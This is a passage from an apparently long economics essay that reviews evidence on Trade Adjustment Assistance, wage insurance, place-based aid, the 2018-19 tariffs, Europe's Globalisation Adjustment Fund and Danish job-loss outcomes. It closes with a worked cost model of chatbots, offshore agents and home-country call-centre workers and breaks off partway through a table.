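About half of the workers whom TAA covered in the mid-2000s took up a substantial benefit, such as training or extended income support. It is hard to know whether this left them better off, because nobody can see what they would have earned without the programme, and other unemployed workers are an imperfect comparison. A machinist who expects a new job within a month has little reason to sign up for two years of classes, so those who do sign up probably have worse prospects than most. Their later earnings can look poor even if the training helped.

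Early evaluators had no good way around this problem, and their results were discouraging. Leibenluft describes a 1981 study in which Mathematica, a research firm, compared people who began receiving TAA in 1976 with people who had only unemployment insurance. It concluded that the services had done little to reduce recipients' losses. When Mathematica studied recipients from the late 1980s, it found that training had no substantial effect on earnings in the first three years. In 2011, Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci found no gain in employment for recipients as a whole. They did find that training raised the chance of finding work by 10 to 12 percentage points, but the recipients who chose to train may already have been more determined.

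### Four years after the layoff

In 2004 the Labor Department commissioned a much larger evaluation, which Mathematica carried out with Social Policy Research Associates. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) summarises it. The evaluators could not use a lottery, which would have given the cleanest answer, because TAA was an entitlement and they could not refuse benefits to eligible workers. Instead they took workers in 25 states whose petitions the department had certified between November 2005 and October 2006, and matched them with similar unemployment insurance claimants who were not eligible for TAA. They matched on age, education, health, previous pay, years in the job, union membership, local area and date of layoff, among other things.

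Nearly 66% of TAA participants entered some kind of training, compared with 27% of the comparison group, and participants spent about eight times as many weeks in it. They therefore earned much less for the first two years, as the evaluators had expected. The evaluators also expected participants to earn more than the comparison group once the training ended, as trainees had in studies of other programmes, but that did not clearly happen.

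How close participants came depends on which of the evaluators' two comparison groups is used. The first included all similar claimants, some of whom had found work within weeks. It probably makes TAA look worse than it was, because more than 90% of participants had been out of work long enough to move on to TAA's extended income support. The second included only claimants who had used up their ordinary benefits. It may make TAA look better than it was, since some participants might have found jobs sooner without the programme.

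| Participants compared with | All similar claimants | Claimants who used up their benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks worked in year four | About the same | About 3 more |
| Earnings in year four | $3,300 less | No different |
| Extra earnings needed every year from year five to retirement, for participants to come out ahead | $2,124 | $757 |

Younger participants had caught up by the middle of the third year, but older ones were still behind at the end of the fourth. People who used TAA money for training did better than those who drew income support without training. By the final quarter, the trainees were 11.3 percentage points more likely to have a job than the claimants who had used up their benefits. Only 37% of employed trainees worked in the occupation they had trained for.

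Over the four years, participants had less total income than the matched comparison group, even with the allowances included. They spent a long time out of work and then returned at lower hourly wages than that group. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (2013), the programme produced a net loss for participants and for the rest of society, totalling $53,802 per participant. The calculation compared the change in participants' output, measured by their pay and fringe benefits, with what the programme spent.

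That figure badly damaged the programme's reputation. David Muhlhausen of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, used the evaluation in 2013 to argue that TAA was ineffective and costly.

The $53,802 net loss, though, reflects how well the programme helped workers adjust more than how well it compensated them. About half of participants received income support without TAA-funded training, and the rules of the time allowed waivers from training for people who expected to retire. A sewing-machine operator of 63 who lives on the allowances until her pension starts produces nothing in those years and so adds to the net loss, but a compensation scheme can reasonably support her. Kennedy, who wanted the emphasis on "adjustment", might have called her case a failure, but a union that saw the programme as payment for a broken bargain would disagree.

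### Petitions that went to lenient investigators

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found a better comparison inside the programme. The Labor Department assigned petitions to investigators mainly by how many cases each already had, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Similar groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have quite different chances of approval simply because different investigators handled their petitions.

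The method has four steps.

1. For each petition, calculate what share of the investigator's other cases ended in approval. This is the investigator's leniency.
2. Compare petitions only within the same narrow industry, and adjust for the investigator's experience of that industry, because some investigators specialised.
3. Measure how much leniency affects approval. Hyman found that an investigator who was 10 percentage points more lenient raised a worker's chance of approval by about 6 points.
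4. Divide the difference in workers' later earnings by the difference in their chances of approval.

Suppose one set of petitions goes to investigators who approve 50% of cases and a similar set goes to investigators who approve 80%. The gap in leniency is 30 points, so approval is about 18 points more likely in the second set. If workers in the second set later earn $1,800 a year more on average, and approval is the only thing that differs, then approval is worth $1,800 ÷ 0.18 = $10,000 a year to the workers whose approval depended on which investigators handled their petitions.

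Hyman applied this to about 300,000 displaced workers, using pay records for up to ten years before and after the decision on their petition. The assignment of investigators appears to have been random, since workers' earlier pay, age and education hardly predicted which kind of investigator they got, and approved workers earned no more than others before the layoff.

Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years after the decision they had earned about $50,000 more in total. Roughly two-thirds of the gain came from working more of the time and a third from higher pay. The yearly gain was large at first but shrank to nothing by the tenth year. The 2022 version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, which the Census Bureau published, has the same main results.

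The gains faded only in states where TAA training was short. Workers from states where training was longer than the median kept theirs. Hyman suggests that short courses taught skills that employers later stopped wanting. That fits the findings that 62% of trainees took vocational courses and that approval had no effect on formal education. It is a reasonable guess, but states that pay for longer training may differ in other ways too. The 2012 evaluation found that the length of training did not seem to matter, although D'Amico and Schochet warn that this part of their analysis does not establish cause.

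Approval also led workers to move, which the China shock alone mostly did not do. Among workers from counties with high unemployment, approval raised the chance of taking a job in another commuting zone by about 20 percentage points and the chance of changing industry by about 28 points. The workers who moved seem to account for most of the earnings gain, though they chose to move and may not have been typical.

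The assistance was well worth it for the workers, who by Hyman's estimate got a return of 49.5% a year on the earnings they gave up. The return to society depends on how much each dollar raised in tax harms the economy.

| Economic loss per dollar of tax raised | Yearly return to society |
|---|---|
| None | 17.0% |
| 25 cents | 9.1% |
| 50 cents | 4.0% |
| 75 cents | 0% |
| $1 | −3.0% |

The extra tax that trainees paid on their higher earnings did not cover the programme's cost.

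I would be wrong to treat $50,000 as exact.

Hyman regards the $50,000 estimate as too low, because the approved group includes people who never enrolled. But if half of them enrolled, and approval did nothing for the rest, each participant must have gained about $100,000. Participants had earned an average of $26,880 a year, so that is nearly four years' pay, which is a lot to expect from mostly vocational courses. Hyman's year-by-year estimates also add up to well over $50,000, apparently in part because the two calculations treat missing pay records differently. It is therefore more certain that the assistance raised earnings than by how much.

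### Why the two studies disagree

The comparison groups probably matter most. Mathematica could match workers on age, pay and town, but not on how far demand for their skills had collapsed. Hyman's data show how much this can distort the results. Comparing approved and denied workers directly, even with statistical adjustments, makes approval appear to cost workers $964 a year. When Hyman instead used differences in investigators' leniency, he estimated a gain of $10,256 a year from the same records.

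Timing also hurt the workers in the 2012 evaluation. Most of them lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, and about half of the trainees finished their courses after the Great Recession had begun. Most of the comparison group had gone back to work before the recession. Hyman's records run from 1990 to 2011, so they include many people who finished training in ordinary years.

Hyman's longer follow-up explains only part of the difference between his results and Mathematica's. Ten years of data capture more of the gain than four, but the gains Hyman found appear soon after training ends and then fade. If Mathematica's participants had followed the same path, they would have been clearly ahead by the fourth year.

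The two studies also describe different people. Hyman's method measures the effect on workers whose approval depended on which investigator they got. Almost any investigator would approve a textile mill that had obviously lost its orders to China, so its workers contribute little to the estimate. The borderline cases may include many people who lost their jobs partly to automation, and their prospects may have been better than those of workers in the clear cases. Hyman found no significant difference in the effect between industries with high and low exposure to trade, which is some reassurance. The sample also leaves out Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin, and consists largely of workers from stand-alone factories.

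Hyman's design is more convincing than the 2012 evaluation's on whether approval helped. The 2012 evaluation is still good evidence of what happens when a government puts people through two years of training and they finish during a recession.

### How wage insurance worked

Training suits a 35-year-old worker better than a 58-year-old, who has few years left to use a new skill. TAA offered older workers wage insurance. Few people used the early version, partly because of its 26-week deadline. A permanent version dropped that deadline in 2009. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) studied this version, which had paid more than 30,000 people an average of about $5,600 each by 2021.

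It still covered half the wage gap, so while the payments lasted a worker's income was

new wage + ½ × (old wage − new wage)

Total payments were still limited to $10,000, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000 a year. Both limits were a little higher between 2009 and 2011. Payments could run for up to two years, counted from when the worker found a job or when ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first.

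The table shows what a hypothetical worker would receive from four different jobs. She is 53, earned $50,000 at a factory that closed, and has unemployment benefits that last six months.

| New wage | Starts work after | Wage insurance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 3 months | $5,000 a year for two years | $10,000 |
| $40,000 | 12 months | $5,000 a year for 18 months | $7,500 |
| $30,000 | 3 months | $10,000 a year for one year, then the limit applies | $10,000 |
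| $50,000 | 3 months | Nothing | $0 |

In the first case, her income is $45,000 for two years and then $40,000. In the second, six months of her two years run out before she starts work, so she loses $2,500 in wage insurance as well as the pay she missed while waiting. In the third, the limit leaves her with only her $30,000 wage in the second year.

That year she earns $20,000 less than she did at the factory. However, 85% of recipients did not reach the limit.

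The payments temporarily make a $40,000 offer worth $45,000, so a displaced worker has more reason to look hard for work and less reason to hold out for something better. But she may settle for a bad job and be stuck in it when the payments stop.

### Workers on either side of 50

Only workers who were at least 50 when they found a new job could receive wage insurance. Someone aged 50 and one month is much like someone aged 49 and eleven months, and neither chose the date of the layoff. If employment jumps at exactly 50, the cause is probably something that changes at that birthday. Hyman and colleagues used this comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, to study 76,500 displaced workers from about 1,000 firms. They left out workers who turned 50 in the months after their layoff, because those workers became eligible partway through that period.

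At 50, access to wage insurance changes, but federal disability insurance also becomes easier to get, and people who receive it mostly stop working. The economists therefore made the same comparison at age 50 among workers whose petitions the Labor Department had denied. Those workers had easier access to disability insurance but no wage insurance, so the difference between the two groups should isolate the effect of wage insurance. The table shows the jump at 50, two years after the layoff, in percentage points.

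| | Certified workers | Denied workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job | +8.8 | −7.7 | 16.5 |
| Earnings as a share of old pay | +7.0 | −7.1 | 14.1 |

Over the first two years, eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points. The effect then faded to nearly zero by the fourth year. Eligible workers were no more likely to find a job eventually, but they found one about three months sooner. Over four years, they earned $18,260 more than similar ineligible workers, who earned $68,630. These earnings exclude the wage insurance payments.

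Eligible workers earned no less in their first new job than ineligible workers and were no more likely to leave it quickly, so the fear that they would end up in bad jobs did not come true. One reason may be that employers offer less to people who have been out of work for a long time, so going back sooner made up for being less choosy. There is no sign that the scheme drew people into growing industries, as its early supporters had hoped it would.

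Much of the $18,260 gain comes from the comparison with denied workers. In the NBER's summary of *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, the earnings of denied workers just over 50 fall about $14,000 behind those of denied workers just under 50 within four years. The gain among certified workers alone is therefore roughly $4,000. The $18,260 is right only if certified workers would have suffered the same drop at 50 without wage insurance, and there is decent evidence that they would have. Disability rules loosen at both 50 and 55, but wage insurance does not change at 55. Employment among certified workers falls at 55 by about as much as it falls at 50 among denied workers.

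Even the larger figure is small compared with the loss. Certified workers had earned about $45,000 a year before the layoff, which would have come to $180,000 over four years, and those ineligible for wage insurance lost roughly $110,000 of it. Wage insurance recovered about a sixth of that loss.

### Whether wage insurance paid for itself

Hyman and colleagues estimate that the scheme brought the government more than it cost. They put payments at about $2,970 per eligible worker, including those who never claimed, and administration at $149, for a total of $3,119. By their estimate, the government gained $10,818 per eligible worker, slightly over half from paying less unemployment benefit and the rest from tax on the extra earnings. This excludes any savings on disability insurance. By contrast, TAA as a whole spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000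 each.

The result also holds when the economists use only the certified workers, but then it depends heavily on savings in unemployment benefits, because the tax on an extra $4,000 of earnings would be only about $1,000. TAA could pay income support for two years or more, so getting someone back to work three months early saved a substantial amount. Ordinary unemployment insurance usually stops after 26 weeks, so it saves nothing when a worker returns after 15 months instead of 18. A wage insurance scheme for people without TAA's long benefits might therefore help them just as much but still cost the government money.

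It is also uncertain whether wage insurance would work as well on a larger scale. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, and employers did not know which applicants were. If millions of people had wage insurance, they would compete for the same vacancies, and employers might offer lower wages, knowing that the government would make up part of the difference.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (2021), by Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, used records from Virginia and found that wage insurance raised employment in the short run but had about the same long-run effects as training. According to the later study, those estimates are too low because they compare people in their early fifties with people in their late forties, and employment falls with age anyway. Rules that look minor also seem to determine whether wage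 insurance has any effect. A Canadian experiment in five cities covered 75% of the wage gap and had modest effects, but participants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few did. In Germany few workers took part, perhaps because they had to apply before starting the new job.

### Votes and demands for protection

TAA also had a political purpose. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists its goals as easing transition, compensating injury and helping to "bleed political pressure for protectionism". According to the Labor Department's summary of the benefit-cost study, TAA's benefits could outweigh its costs if it made free-trade policies even modestly easier to enact.

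Import competition had created political pressure for the assistance to relieve. Autor and colleagues report that voters in American places exposed to Chinese imports turned towards strongly conservative Republicans, often at the expense of moderate Democrats. In Europe, voters in exposed places moved towards nationalist parties.

Leibenluft describes three studies of whether TAA softened this reaction.

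- Yotam Margalit studied the 2004 presidential election, using TAA applications to measure job losses from trade. Voters turned against the incumbent party more when jobs went to foreign competition than when they went for other reasons, and the effect was larger where the government had denied help to more of the applicants. Margalit checked whether officials had simply denied more petitions in Democratic-leaning counties, and found that this did not explain the result.
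- Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc used 25 years of county data. Places with more successful TAA petitions sent fewer requests for tariff protection, while rejected petitions had no such effect.
- Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump won a lower share of the vote in counties with higher TAA approval rates, in both the 2016 Republican primary and the general election. The effect was statistically significant but modest.

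All three point the same way, which is some evidence, but they compare counties, and approval was not random across counties. Hyman found that petitions filed by companies were about 22 percentage points more likely to succeed than those filed by state career centres. A county with cooperative employers would have had a higher approval rate and perhaps less anger about trade to begin with. Hyman's method could separate the effect of approval from such existing differences, by comparing the votes of places whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those of places whose petitions went to strict ones.

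It is also unclear whether approval calmed people or rejection angered them. Kim and Pelc's results favour the first explanation, since rejected petitions had no effect on demands for tariffs. Margalit's results are consistent with either. If rejection angered people, a scheme that raises hopes and then turns applicants away could be worse politically than no scheme.

Counting easier trade deals as a benefit to the workers is also odd. Leibenluft argues that politicians used TAA as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the job losses, such as the special safeguards against sudden surges of Chinese imports, which the government could have activated but did not. To the extent that TAA reduced the pressure for protection, it may have increased the number of workers who needed TAA.

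## Aid to places, tariffs and Europe's adjustment fund

Training and wage insurance help displaced workers compete for existing jobs but don't create new ones. That matters in places like Hickory, where few people moved away after the factories closed. The United States has tried to bring work back to such places with very small loan and grant programs and with large-scale tariffs. The European Union set up a common fund that pays mostly for retraining after big layoffs.

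### When aid to a place can help

The usual objection to aiding a place is that it encourages people to stay where there is little work. Autor and colleagues, reviewing the research, describe two conditions under which it could still leave a country better off:

- Firms and workers are more productive near others like themselves, so the most productive gather in large, high-wage regions.
- Obstacles to moving leave some people stuck in smaller places with low pay.

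The second condition clearly held after the China shock. The first is harder to establish, but an example shows how it could hold. Suppose a sawmill near Larkfield, the invented furniture town, loses its main customer and closes. The remaining furniture factory must buy wood from further away, and may close as well. The sawmill's owner has no reason to consider that second loss when deciding whether to close. A grant that kept the sawmill open might save both sets of jobs, which no payment to a laid-off sawyer could do.

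Aid to a place can also reach people whom a scheme for displaced workers misses, such as school-leavers who never got a factory job, or children whose schools lost money when the local tax base shrank.

But if a subsidised warehouse in Larkfield followed the hiring pattern of other new employers in exposed places, former factory workers would fill only about six of every 100 jobs. A government could make the subsidy depend on hiring people from the closed factory, but it would then be aiding particular workers and would have to check who they were. Without that condition, the subsidy may be a sensible investment in the town, but it's a poor way to compensate people for what they lost when the factory closed.

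Speed probably matters too, since a new employer who arrives while the laid-off workers are still looking for work is more likely to hire them. Autor and colleagues note that little research has tested whether aid to places reduces the damage from globalisation.

### Two small American programmes

American experience can't settle the question because the government spent so little. In 1993, alongside the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), Congress created the Community Adjustment and Investment Program, which offered loans, loan guarantees and grants in counties that had lost jobs to the agreement. According to Leibenluft, the program received less than $45 million in all and took more than three years to write its guidelines and start paying. In 2001, federal auditors looked at six communities that had lost many jobs to imports and called the available help "limited, targeted,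 and short-term".

The Senate passed a larger scheme, TAA for Communities, in 2002, but negotiators dropped it from the final bill. Congress enacted a version in 2009, when it also extended TAA to service workers, but had repealed that version by 2012. Opponents argued that it duplicated the work of the Economic Development Administration, a federal agency whose duties include helping communities harmed by changes in trade. They were right about its duties, but its budget was normally far too small to help every town that had lost its factories.

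### What the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 did

Between 2018 and 2019, the first Trump administration raised the average American tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1% to 21.0%, partly to bring back manufacturing jobs. China raised its average tariff on American goods from 8.0% to 21.8%. The American tariffs mostly protected industrial areas of the Midwest and South, including North Carolina, so in practice they were aid to those places.

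Autor, Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Help for the Heartland*, found that these tariffs neither raised nor lowered employment. A later version, *Help for the Heartland* (2026), follows 722 commuting zones month by month to the end of 2023, which gives firms five years to respond. The economists measured how much protection each industry received as

protection of industry i = 100 × γᵢ × Σₖ (ρᵢₖ × τ̂ᵢₖ)

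Here ρᵢₖ is the share of American spending on the industry's goods that went to imports from country k before the trade war, and τ̂ᵢₖ is the rise in the tariff on those imports, measured as the change in the logarithm of one plus the tariff. The formula includes γᵢ, the share of the industry's American output that it sold at home, because a tariff doesn't protect exports. A zone's protection is the average of its industries' protection, weighted by their shares of local jobs.

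Suppose the tariff on Chinese furniture rises from zero to 25%, Chinese goods account for 10% of American spending on furniture, and American furniture-makers sell 90% of their output at home. The industry's protection is 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 × ln(1.25), or about 2.0. Furniture provides a fifth of Larkfield's jobs, so if nothing else gets a tariff, the town's protection is about 0.4. That would put it among the most protected zones in the country.

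The economists' estimates for 2018 to 2023 imply that Larkfield, which has 15,000 people of working age, would have about 80 more jobs than without the tariffs. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 100 jobs to a gain of about 260. A heavily protected town might therefore have gained some jobs, but there is no sign that it gained factory work. The estimates imply more service jobs in Larkfield and about 50 fewer manufacturing jobs, though the manufacturing figure is also too imprecise to distinguish from no change. In the average zone, the tariffs raised the share of people in work by only 0.07 percentage points.

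The tariffs reduced imports from the countries they targeted, and other foreign suppliers replaced only a small part of them. Protected American industries sold more, but at least half of the increase came from higher prices, and firms raised their spending on machinery by considerably more than their payrolls. Some protected industries, including furniture, machinery and metal products, also paid more for materials.

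In the first two years, the average level of protection was associated with an extra $157 a year in income per person, but about two-thirds of that came from businesses and investments. The gain had faded by 2023.

China's tariffs cost jobs at first, in crop production and in the transport and business services around it, but the loss had mostly faded by 2023. The federal government responded with the Market Facilitation Program, which paid farmers more than $23 billion between late 2018 and early 2020, over 500 times what the NAFTA community programme received. The first payments went out in the year the trade war began. Most recipients didn't have to show that they had lost a sale. Instead, the government multiplied their acreage by a county rate, which in 2019 ranged from $15 to $150 an acre. North Dakota and Montana received a lot of money even though China's tariffs barely touched their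 main crops. The payments raised employment in the places that got them, and they show that the American government could compensate people for trade losses within months when it chose to.

The tariffs also made people in protected zones more likely to call themselves Republicans and to vote for Donald Trump in 2020 and 2024. The effect was strongest where the China shock had been worst, although those places gained no more jobs than others. Survey answers give no sign that residents thought their incomes had risen. Autor and colleagues suggest that voters were rewarding Trump for confronting China. If so, the reasoning behind TAA was incomplete, because it assumed that people who wanted protection mainly wanted to be no worse off.

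The data end before the renewed tariff increases of 2025. They also can't show what tariffs might have done in 2001, when the factories were still open. By 2018, many of the people who had worked in them had retired or changed occupation.

### How Europe's fund works

The European Union created the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund in 2007 for workers who had lost their jobs because of changes in world trade. In 2009 it added people laid off because of the financial crisis. Since 2021 the fund has covered any large restructuring, whatever the cause. This makes it closer to a universal scheme, but only for big layoffs.

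A worker can't apply, and neither can a union. The government of a member country applies, and the process has four main steps.

1. An employer, together with its suppliers and the firms it supplies, cuts at least 200 jobs within four months. Before 2021 the threshold was 500. Governments can also combine job losses across a region, and can ask for an exception in small labour markets.
2. The government has 12 weeks to apply to the European Commission, which assesses the application.
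3. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have six weeks to approve the money.
4. The country spends it within two years on services such as training, job-search help and advice on starting a business.

The EU pays at least 60% of a package's cost and the country pays the rest. In countries entitled to more from the EU's main employment fund, the EU share can reach 85%. According to EUR-Lex's *European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers (2021-2027)*, a summary of the 2021 law, allowances and hiring incentives can make up at most 35% of a package, and people receive them only if they are training or looking for work. In Kennedy's terms, the fund pays mostly for adjustment rather than assistance.

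According to the European Commission's *Activities of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers* (2025), Belgium, Germany and Denmark submitted all seven applications from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the four applications with the most layoffs. The last column gives the number of calendar days from the government's application to final approval.

| Employer | Workers laid off | Workers the country planned to help | EU money | Days |
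|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Hool, vehicles, Belgium | 2,411 | 2,397 | €8.0 million | 191 |
| Vallourec, metals, Germany | 1,518 | 835 | €3.0 million | 161 |
| Makro, retail, Belgium | 1,431 | 421 | €2.8 million | 142 |
| Danish Crown, food, Denmark | 751 | 390 | €1.9 million | 140 |

The Commission met its legal deadlines in all seven cases, but the quickest approval still took 139 days. In the mid-2000s, the US Labor Department took an average of 32 days to investigate a TAA petition. This comparison slightly overstates TAA's advantage, because a European government can start the training at its own expense and claim the money back later. Countries that can afford to do this lose little from the delay, but those that can't have to wait, which makes the fund less useful in an emergency.

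The seven applications aimed to help 5,643 people in total, at an average cost to the EU of €3,759 per person. Countries don't always request help for every affected worker. In two cases, Belgium requested it only for workers from Wallonia, its French-speaking south, because it expected Flemish workers to find jobs with existing support.

The European Commission's *Mid-term evaluation of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers* (2025) counts 18 applications to the fund between May 2021 and the end of 2024. The fund could spend up to €186 million a year, in 2018 prices, but the EU cut the limit to €30 million from 2024 because countries were asking for so little and the EU needed money for Ukraine and other emergencies. At €3,759 a person, €30 million would help about 8,000 people a year across the EU.

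### Whether the fund gets people back to work

In the final reports that governments submitted in 2023 and 2024, 64% of the people helped had a job by the end of the two-year programme. EU Reporter's *European Globalisation Adjustment Fund (EGF)* (2025) gives a higher figure, 81% in a new job within 18 months of receiving support. The two figures were measured at different points, and some people find work only after their course ends.

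Neither figure shows that the fund worked, because some of these workers would have found jobs anyway and nobody compared them with similar people who had no such help. Even with comparison groups, American research on TAA reached opposite conclusions depending on the group chosen. The Commission unit that coordinates the fund carried out the 2025 evaluation, with full results for only seven of the 18 cases.

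### Automation and workers about to lose their jobs

The law lists "digitisation or automation" among the causes of job loss the fund exists to address. A clerk whose work goes to a chatbot therefore has the same standing as a steelworker whose mill loses its orders to China, and nobody has to prove which of the two happened. Governments did not give automation as the cause in any of the seven applications from 2023 and 2024. They blamed a crisis at the company in five cases, trade in one, and, in the remaining one, overcapacity in the paper industry and a change in the kind of heating people buy.

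The threshold may be a bigger obstacle than the cause. An insurer that gradually replaces its claims clerks, laying off 30 a month for a year, cuts 360 jobs but never more than 120 in any four months, so its workers normally wouldn't qualify. An employer that just stops hiring clerks will never reach the threshold.

Until 2026, the fund helped only people who had already lost their jobs. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1139* (2026) extended it to people still in work whose employer has announced plans to make them redundant. The employer, which must be planning at least 200 redundancies in one country, makes the request and pays the national share of the cost. The government has to forward a complete request within 15 working days and can't add conditions. The money pays for training and guidance but not for allowances, since these workers still have wages.

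The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Support for workers affected by imminent job displacement in enterprises undergoing restructuring* (2026), limits each company to €4 million per country per year. It reserves 40% of the fund for people already out of work, though any of that money unused at the end of June can go to workers facing imminent displacement.

Starting aid before the layoff is an improvement for workers, who under TAA could wait months for anyone to contact them. But it also creates an awkward incentive, because a profitable company that replaces its clerks with software can now ask the EU to pay 60% or more of the cost of retraining them. The rules forbid using the money for anything that national law or a collective agreement already obliges the employer to provide, but they don't exclude employers that could afford to pay. Lawmakers respond that companies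 planning large layoffs are often in financial trouble. That fits most of the recent cases, though it may fit automation less well. The change may be short-lived, because the regulation expires at the end of 2027.

### Money that crosses borders

Belgium asked for €16.3 million of the €21.2 million that governments requested from Europe's adjustment fund in 2023 and 2024. The money comes from the common EU budget, so taxpayers in Ireland or Poland helped pay to retrain Belgian shop and factory workers. The American record has no equivalent, because TAA was one country's programme for its own workers.

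The transfer is possible because the member countries already share a budget, a parliament that can vote on it and a law that sets out who may claim. The fund does not identify or tax those who gained from a layoff. If a German insurer ends its contract with a call centre in Manila, the Filipino agents have no claim on the fund, however much the insurer saves.

### Denmark and the universal alternative

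Denmark has used the fund, but laid-off Danish workers depend mainly on national support, which doesn't require proof that imports or machines took the job. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022) compares how displaced workers fare in Denmark and six other European countries. Earlier studies defined layoffs and comparison groups so differently that their results could have suggested that Danes lost more than Italians. The paper applies the same definitions to every country. It covers workers aged 50 or under who had been with an employer for at least three years and lost their jobs when a workplace of 50 or more people shrank by at least 30%, and it matches each of them with a similar worker who was not displaced.

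| Country | Earnings after one year | Earnings after five years | Chance of having a job after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 points |
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 points |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 points |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 points |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 points |
| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 points |
| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 points |

The main difference is whether displaced workers find another job. In Italy, Spain and Portugal, 15% to 25% of the workers displaced in 2010 had not found a job five years later.

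Bertheau and colleagues observe that earnings losses after job loss are smallest where the welfare state is most generous, but their research design compares workers within each country and can't isolate the effect of a policy. Countries also differ in how many jobs are available, and the Spanish data begin only in 2007, so they are dominated by the financial crisis and its aftermath. *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss* (2022), a press release about the study from the VATT Institute for Economic Research, goes further than the study and links Denmark's smaller losses to its welfare state.

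Even in Denmark, displaced workers were still losing 12% of their earnings five years after the layoff. They had earned about €40,300 a year, so the loss came to more than €4,600 a year. Those with jobs earned about 4% less per day than their matched counterparts, and a little under half of that gap arose because they had moved to employers that pay everyone less. Unemployment benefits and training can shorten the search for a job, but they don't make up for a lower wage in the new job. The American wage insurance scheme did, though only for older workers and for two years at most.

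## How AI moves work between countries, and what has happened to jobs so far

TTEC and Concentrix, two of the call-centre companies on the list of TAA petitions that the US Labor Department could not process, also employ people in the Philippines. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that Concentrix is opening a site in Quezon City that it expects to create 4,000 jobs, and that TTEC has allegedly suspended at least 1,500 Filipino agents. AI could have contributed to either change, or to neither, since it can replace Filipino agents but can also help them do work that used to stay in the United States.

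### What it costs to answer a customer

In the task-trade theory of the 2000s, a firm moved a task abroad when lower foreign wages outweighed the extra time that distance added. AI gives the firm another option, which is to let software do the task and have a person take over when the software fails. For a customer query, the costs per query are:

home = h × w

offshore = h × βt × w*

chatbot = p + f × (c + k)

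The wages w and w* and the distance penalty βt are defined as before, and h is the time the query takes at home. The chatbot costs p per query and fails on a share f of queries. Each failure costs the firm c + k, where c is the price of the cheapest person who can answer and k is the damage from annoying the customer first.

According to *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, an online essay, calls handled by people cost $2 to $10 each, while AI agents will cost pennies. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example still pays $30 an hour in Ohio and can hire workers in Manila for $6 an hour. Its chatbot costs 20 cents a query, and each failure causes $3 of damage.

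| Query | Minutes in Ohio | Minutes in Manila | Chatbot fails | Cost in Ohio | Cost in Manila | Cost with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When is my payment due? | 10 | 20 | 10% | $5.00 | $2.00 | $0.70 |
| Why is my bill wrong? | 16 | 48 | 80% | $8.00 | $4.80 | $6.44 |
| Why did you reject my claim? | 20 | 120 | 95% | $10.00 | $12.00 | $12.55 |

Before it adopts the chatbot, the insurer handles payment and billing queries in Manila and rejected claims in Ohio. The chatbot takes over the payment queries because it rarely fails on them. The billing queries stay with agents, even though the chatbot costs only 20 cents per query, because four out of five would end up with an agent anyway. The essay reports that some companies dismissed call-centre workers and rehired them shortly afterwards, as one would expect if they had underestimated how often the chatbot would fail.

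Suppose the insurer also gives its agents an AI assistant, which looks up policies and drafts letters for another 20 cents a query. It cuts the time for a rejected claim from 120 minutes to 80 in Manila, where agents know less about American insurance, and from 20 minutes to 18 in Ohio. The claim now costs $8.20 in Manila and $9.20 in Ohio, so the insurer moves the work to Manila. If the assistant had cut the time by a third in both places, the claim would have cost $6.87 in Ohio and the work would have stayed there. An assistant moves work abroad only if it cuts the distant worker's time by a larger proportion than the home worker's.

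The assistant also cuts the time a billing query takes in Manila from 48 minutes to 40. The next table shows how many jobs are involved if the insurer gets a million queries a year and each agent works 2,000 hours.

| Query | Number a year | Jobs before AI | Jobs after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 600,000 | 100 in Manila | 10 in Manila |
| Billing | 300,000 | 120 in Manila | 100 in Manila |
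| Rejected claims | 100,000 | 17 in Ohio | 67 in Manila |
| All | 1,000,000 | 220 in Manila, 17 in Ohio | 177 in Manila, none in Ohio |

Manila loses 110 jobs and gains 67, but a national total would show only the net loss of 43. The agents who used to read out payment dates may not be the ones the insurer hires to argue about claims. Manila could end up with more jobs than it started with if the assistant led other insurers to send work there for the first time.

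### Three routes to a lost job

The example contains two of the routes by which AI can displace workers across a border, and a small change to it gives another.

- **AI replaces offshore workers.** The chatbot answers the payment queries, and the agents in Manila lose their jobs because of a decision in Ohio.
- **AI makes offshore workers better substitutes for home workers.** The assistant lets agents in Manila handle rejected claims, and the claims staff in Ohio lose their jobs.
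- **AI services bought from abroad replace local workers.** A bank in Manila buys a chatbot from an American company to answer its Filipino customers, and its own agents lose their jobs. Part of what it used to pay them now leaves the country.

The same formula gives the order in which these might happen. A chatbot is worth using when

f < (c − p) / (c + k)

so the more a person costs, the more failures a firm will put up with. The table applies this to the payment query. The agent who serves the Manila bank's customers takes 10 minutes, because there is no distance to overcome.

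| Who answers now | Cost per query | Chatbot is worth using if it fails on fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in Ohio, for American customers | $5.00 | 60% |
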